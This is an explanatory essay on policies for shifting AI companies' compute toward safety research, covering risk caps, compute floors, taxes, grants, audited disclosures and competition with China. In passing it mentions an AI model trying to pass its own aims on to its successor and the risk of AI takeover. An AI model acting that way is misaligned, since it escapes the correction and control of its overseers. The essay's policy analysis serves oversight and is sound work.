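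The paper on ceilings and deadlines shows how hard it would be to keep a promise of low risk. It caps the danger at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and keeps the 12-month limit on delay. By the end of the takeoff period, safety knowledge would have to cut the final model's state risk by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no division of compute can meet both limits.

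In one plan, the company puts all its compute into safety for a year without advancing capability. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent and keep the rest on safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level.

At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of their services over five years, about 35 times as much as in the front-loaded schedule. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a gentler version of the plan would keep the same promises, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable.

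If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would stretch the takeoff period to 30 months and add enough state risk to raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In that case, taking compute from customers would deprive them of services for no benefit, but it wouldn't change the risk. Someone who doubts safety research therefore has a good reason to prefer taking the compute from customers. Across ten versions of the safety technology, raising the safety share by taking compute from customers always lowered the risk, by 7 to 44 points. The effect of slowing capability research whenever the danger reached a cap ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24.

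### One company, a fixed supply of chips and visible shares

The model covers a single company that does what the regulator tells it, but real companies would react to a rule. In Gan's model of three racing companies, when a rule raises every company's safety share to 25 percent, the companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. That result is extreme because the racing model does not include revenue from customers. Still, if a rule sets only the safety share, companies can move chips from customers to capability research, so a regulator would also need to limit the capability share.

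The 12-month deadline is a crude stand-in for competition from a rival country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the rival directly and finds that a pause gets harder to sustain as compute grows, because a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier that the pause holds in place.

The model also assumes that the company's compute grows at the same rate whatever it does. In practice, revenue from customers helps pay for the next year's chips. If serving fewer customers meant buying fewer chips, taking the safety compute from customers would also slow capability research, and the difference between the two sources would shrink.

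Gan assumes that multiplying the safety share by 20 speeds up learning only 2.7-fold, and that a growing stock of chips adds nothing to learning at a fixed share. This may be too pessimistic for a company with capable agents. In one of the 13 possibilities, safety research benefits from the growing number of chips. The fixed rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 59 percent at full speed to 35 percent, a drop of 24 points compared with 17 in the baseline. But if agents do safety research badly, the return to safety compute could be lower than Gan assumes.

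Finally, the model assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the company uses its chips. If a company reported the 14.8 percent safety share from the constant schedule, but a third of that, about 5 points, was actually capability research, safety researchers would learn 20 percent faster than in the baseline instead of the 36 percent the regulator expects. The takeoff period would also end half a month early, because some of the compute that customers gave up would have sped up development of the models the rule was meant to make safer.

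## How could compute be moved toward safety, and could the move be checked?

A regulator who can't see how a company uses its chips can still tax compute, fund outside researchers or publish a target. Directly setting how much compute goes to each kind of work gives more control, but someone then has to check the amounts from inside the company.

### Norms, taxes and grants

The lightest option is a voluntary norm. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have asked for at least a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. Budgets include salaries, and safety research tends to need more people and fewer chips, so a company could meet this norm with well under a third of its R&D compute. To reach a third of compute, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold from its reported 6 percent. Companies that ignore a norm face no penalty, and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had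 no penalty for missing it.

A tax on chips makes all compute more expensive, including compute for serving customers and for safety research. It reduces total compute without much changing the share that goes to safety, so it helps safety mainly through the money it raises. A 10 percent tax on Anthropic's compute bill of about $40 billion a year would raise up to $4 billion. That is about equal to the combined total for five leading labs' safety compute and three large funders' grants in the earlier rough estimate, which was based on spending in the first half of 2026.

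A tax on R&D compute alone would change the split. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, compares such a tax with a cap. A cap suits a danger that appears suddenly at some level of capability, because nobody knows what tax rate would keep companies below that level. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, and it lets companies continue the research they value most. But that research may also be the most dangerous, and the tax deters less of it as research becomes more profitable. A 50 percent tax stops a project that returns $1.30 per dollar of compute, but not one that returns $2.

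felipecalerof would combine a hard cap on each company's R&D compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a limit on the size of single training runs. Companies with an approved plan for handling faster progress could get a higher cap. This would give safety research a commercial return that it usually lacks, since good safety work would earn a company more chips.

Governments can also buy compute and give it to outside researchers, which requires no access to a company's records. If safety gets about 4 percent of Anthropic's current compute bill, or roughly $1.6 billion a year, a $1 billion grant programme would buy a little over 60 percent as much. But outside researchers often can't use the most capable models, which some safety questions require. Grants also don't restrict companies' own capability research, and while chips are scarce, the government would be bidding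 against those companies for them.

### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed compute floors, which are minimum shares of a company's total compute. Its example reserves at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research, including training, experiments and the agents that do the work.

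The customer floor takes most chips away from research while letting companies keep earning revenue. It also addresses a problem in Gan's racing model, where companies that had to raise their safety share took chips from customers to keep capability research going. Serving customers could still help capability research if the company trained on the resulting data, so companies would have to agree neither to train on customers' data nor to buy AI-generated data from outside.

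The safety floor of 25 percent of total compute would take most of the compute left for R&D. If customers get their floor of 70 percent, 30 percent remains for R&D, and safety would get 25/30 of that, or 83 percent. By comparison, giving safety a third of R&D compute would amount to only 10 percent of the total.

Outside auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that claimed customer use was real. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

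These floors are one of four options in the proposal. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A government could also require companies to wait, perhaps nine months, before using a new model for AI research. The most ambitious is a limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors.

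### Why publish the safety research?

A safety floor, meaning a minimum amount of compute for safety research, normally requires a regulator to decide which research counts as safety. That is hard because companies know far more about their experiments than regulators do, and many experiments serve both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and code from the reserved compute. An auditor would then mostly have to check that the work is public.

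Suppose a company uses $10 million of compute on an experiment that finds a faster way to train models. If the company keeps the method secret, it gains a lead worth $30 million. If it has to publish the method, rivals get it too, and the company gains only $5 million. The company would therefore run the experiment only if it could keep the method secret.

This incentive is weaker than it looks, because a company under a floor has to use the chips for something. It spends the $10 million either way, so it still gains more from published capability research worth $5 million to it than from published safety research worth $1 million. A leading company might avoid publishing capability research anyway, to keep rivals from catching up, but a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing it.

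The proposal partly protects against this by starting the floor at around 5 percent of all compute. Little would go wrong even if companies used that entire 5 percent for capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25 percent.

Publication can also make safety research less useful. Publishing an experiment on a company's newest model may reveal how the model works, so the company might experiment on an older or simpler one instead. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for other redactions. Companies would still have to publish any capability progress. They could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, in effect a compute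 grant paid for by the company.

Another version does not require publication. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability findings, and regulators would adjust the floor accordingly. This again requires telling safety research from capability research, though auditors with full access would be better placed to do that than a distant regulator.

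### What a fixed share does badly

The AI Futures Project assumes that capability spillovers from safety research would be worth another 5 percent of compute, so capability research would effectively get 10 percent. In Gan's baseline model, lowering capability research's share from 50 to 10 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28.

Most of that time comes in the first half of the capability gain, which takes about 24.5 months instead of 15. The second half takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9. The company keeps adding chips, so research is already moving quickly again by the time its models are most dangerous.

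The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own proposal. Extra time is worth more late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A fixed share also doesn't reward specific precautions. For example, if a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the most important step is to stop using that model.

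A limit on assessed risk would reward this kind of precaution, and the AI Futures Project prefers such a limit, provided a government can run it well. But assessors would have to estimate a danger that nobody has measured, while companies pressed them for lower estimates. The limit might also do little for alignment research that helps only in the long run.

Another possibility is to combine a cap on capability compute with a wait before companies use new models for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as about as good as the wait, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a very short wait of this kind.

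### Counting the chips

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 scheme begins with a regular public account of each company's compute:

1. The company logs every workload, with details such as its chip-hours, chip type and user. Research entries also link to the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents it started.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the workloads, using both AI and people. Work that makes models more capable counts as capability research even if it also makes them safer. The company estimates idle chips separately.
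3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it didn't count as capability research, picked at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor checks the account.

Agents now start much of the work, so without the links between jobs it would be hard to tell whether a training run belonged to a safety project or a capability project.

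Dean and Larsen give an example disclosure and show how it might look after a company moved compute away from capability research. Both sets of figures are illustrative and don't describe a real company. The table compares them with the AI Futures Project's floors:

| Share of all compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation | AI Futures Project's floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | at least 70% |
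| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | not specified |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% | at most 5% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% | at least 25%, all safety |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | not specified |
| **Other R&D as a share of R&D compute** | **6%** | **37%** | **at least 83%** |

In the first column, other R&D gets 4/68 of R&D compute, or about 6 percent, which happens to match Anthropic's figure for safety. After the reallocation, it gets slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted. But other R&D can include some product development, so safety's share could be lower.

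The scheme limits capability research but doesn't set a minimum for safety research. A company could comply by using all the freed chips to serve customers, so a government that wanted more safety research would still have to require it or pay for it.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They think this delay probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy. They published the scheme quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail.

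### Could companies relabel the work?

If a rule limits capability research, companies have a reason to call it something else. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that experts can mostly agree on and that still slows AI progress when companies reframe their work. Counting everything a company does as capability research would meet both aims but would also restrict safety research and service to customers.

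They therefore exempt some narrow kinds of safety work, but suggest that regulators could drop the exemption if it proved too hard to apply. Without the exemption, the rule would limit safety research along with capability research, so it might still slow AI down but would no longer move compute toward safety.

The random sample makes large-scale relabelling risky. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category was really capability research, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4 percent chance of missing all of it (0.9³⁰). If the fraction was 2 percent, the chance would be 55 percent. These odds assume that the descriptions are honest and that readers can recognise capability research.

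Correct labels aren't enough if auditors see only some of the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every plan to slow AI needs auditors to check both a company's reported uses of compute and whether it has compute it didn't report. Even a rule about which models may do research would fail if a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

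Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under too much pressure to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could easily confirm a large cut in capability research. A reported 19 percent might really be 25 percent, still far below 64 percent. Confirming an increase in safety research would be harder, because the possible error is larger than the AI Futures Project's 5 percent starting floor. Publishing the research would help, since outsiders could see what the safety compute produced.

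Companies would also take the figures more seriously if false ones had legal consequences. Dean and Larsen propose first putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability. Executives would then have a reason to check their staff's numbers.

Measuring the hardware could eventually reduce the need to trust a company's records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that the electric current a chip draws can reveal training that its operator hasn't declared. But *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for checking an international treaty aren't ready. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside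 the companies should be enough to check a national rule.

### Waiting for a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff toward deploying existing AI more widely or toward research that makes further automation safer. That research includes work on safer models and on better defences in society against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

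A conditional rule could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects AI research to speed up only a little should expect companies to stay below the threshold. Even if companies cross it, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. But IFP doesn't set a safety share, so a company might respond by serving more customers and doing no extra safety research.

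IFP wants any policy adopted now to have only minor drawbacks, or to bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. Publishing compute shares would probably meet this standard, and requiring at least 5 percent of compute to go to safety might too, but limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute clearly wouldn't.

The difficulty is noticing the threshold in time. Before the July break-in, OpenAI had underestimated its own model and wasn't monitoring it. A government would need better information than OpenAI had then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency, would help provide that information, and IFP proposes giving it at least $84 million a year, about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's yearly compute bill. IFP also wants the government and industry to build a data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify.

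The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent before the danger is obvious, partly so that companies and auditors can work out the rules. The floor could start small now and rise once a threshold is passed. Companies would then already have the records and auditors they needed if the danger grew quickly.

### Wasted chips and lost benefits

Safety researchers may not have enough good uses for 25 percent of a company's compute. Anthropic now gives its safety teams about 4 percent, so a 25 percent share would give them about six times as much. Their output would rise about 2.5-fold if it grew with the square root of their compute, and less if they had already tried most of their good ideas.

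The AI Futures Project replies that monitoring and some safety research need large amounts of compute. Starting with a low floor would also expose waste while it was still small, because everyone could read the results. Even chips wasted on poor safety research wouldn't be making models stronger. But customers could make better use of those chips, so regulators should raise the floor only as fast as researchers find worthwhile projects.

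IFP warns that slower capability research could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. In the meantime, though, customers would get many more chips. Their share rises from 19 to 51 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, so they could use existing models about 2.7 times as much. This would be valuable if many uses of today's models haven't been found yet, but it can't replace a discovery that only a stronger model could make.

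The company might gain much less than its customers. If the earlier estimates of demand are right, prices would have to fall almost in proportion to the extra supply, at least at first, so 2.7 times as much service would bring in little more revenue. A company is therefore unlikely to choose this split without a rule.

### Would foreign rivals catch up?

A US rule that slowed only American companies could help China catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As agents do more of the research, having more compute increasingly means having more research labour too.

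The remaining advantage would depend on the size of the cut. With China's compute counted as 1 unit and America's as 9, China would use 0.5 units for capability research if it devoted half of its compute to it. If all American AI compute followed Dean and Larsen's example, 19 percent, or about 1.7 units, would go to capability research, still more than three times China's amount. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, the American share would be 5 percent, or 0.45 units, slightly less than China's amount. The calculation is crude because much of each country's compute belongs to companies that don't build leading models.

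The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they learn from American models and methods. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If China came close to overtaking them, the United States could speed up again, because it would still have its chips. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they raced ahead, China could steal more advanced models.

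Publication makes this trade-off harder because China could read the safety research and any capability findings in it. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish only their safety research under a national rule, but would prefer that they publish all their AI research under an international agreement.

### Who would control the rule?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies because auditors can become too close to the companies they check. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers around them may hope for a job at the company, and Karpf thinks industry will capture them unless a government enforces the rules. The auditors needed to check compute floors face the same risk. Publication gives others a chance to catch what these auditors miss, and the AI Futures Project would also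 have the government require audits and set penalties.

Giving the government more power creates a different danger, because officials could use the rule against companies they dislike. Fixed shares offer some protection, because it is hard to single out one company when every leading company has to meet the same percentages. A breach is also easier to prove than bias in a risk assessment. IFP also warns against creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its power, for instance by concentrating control in a few companies.

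A rule that sets the same percentage for every company can still favour large ones. If it left 5 percent of compute for capability research, OpenAI could have used 85,000 of the H100-equivalents it held at the end of 2025. A startup with 20,000 could have used 1,000, perhaps too few to train a competitive model. A rule could avoid this by covering only companies above a certain size, as felipecalerof's tax would. Smaller companies would then catch up with the leaders, which is good for competition, but more companies could build dangerous models.

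### Commitments so far

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have a current commitment to give safety a fixed share of its compute. Neither Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a measurement, nor OpenAI's 20 percent, which is monitoring overhead, is such a commitment. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't set a share of compute for safety. The minimum shares discussed here are still proposals.

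Companies have a reason not to be the first to move compute toward safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* on the July letter that asked Washington for help building tools to slow AI development. Experts told her that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because less careful rivals could get ahead. Verified figures would let a company show its rivals that it had moved its chips, but publishing them wouldn't oblige those rivals to do the same.

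A conditional promise would require less of companies today. ptd (2026) argues in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies should commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd bases the 25 percent figure on nuclear plants, reporting that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs.

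ptd also assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that danger doubles with every five points. On that assumption, models at 205 would be almost 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, and ptd admits that 25 percent would be far too little by then. The hope is that a modest promise would prepare companies for stricter ones. They might accept it more easily because it would cost them nothing until their models reached that score, but until then nobody would know whether they would keep it.
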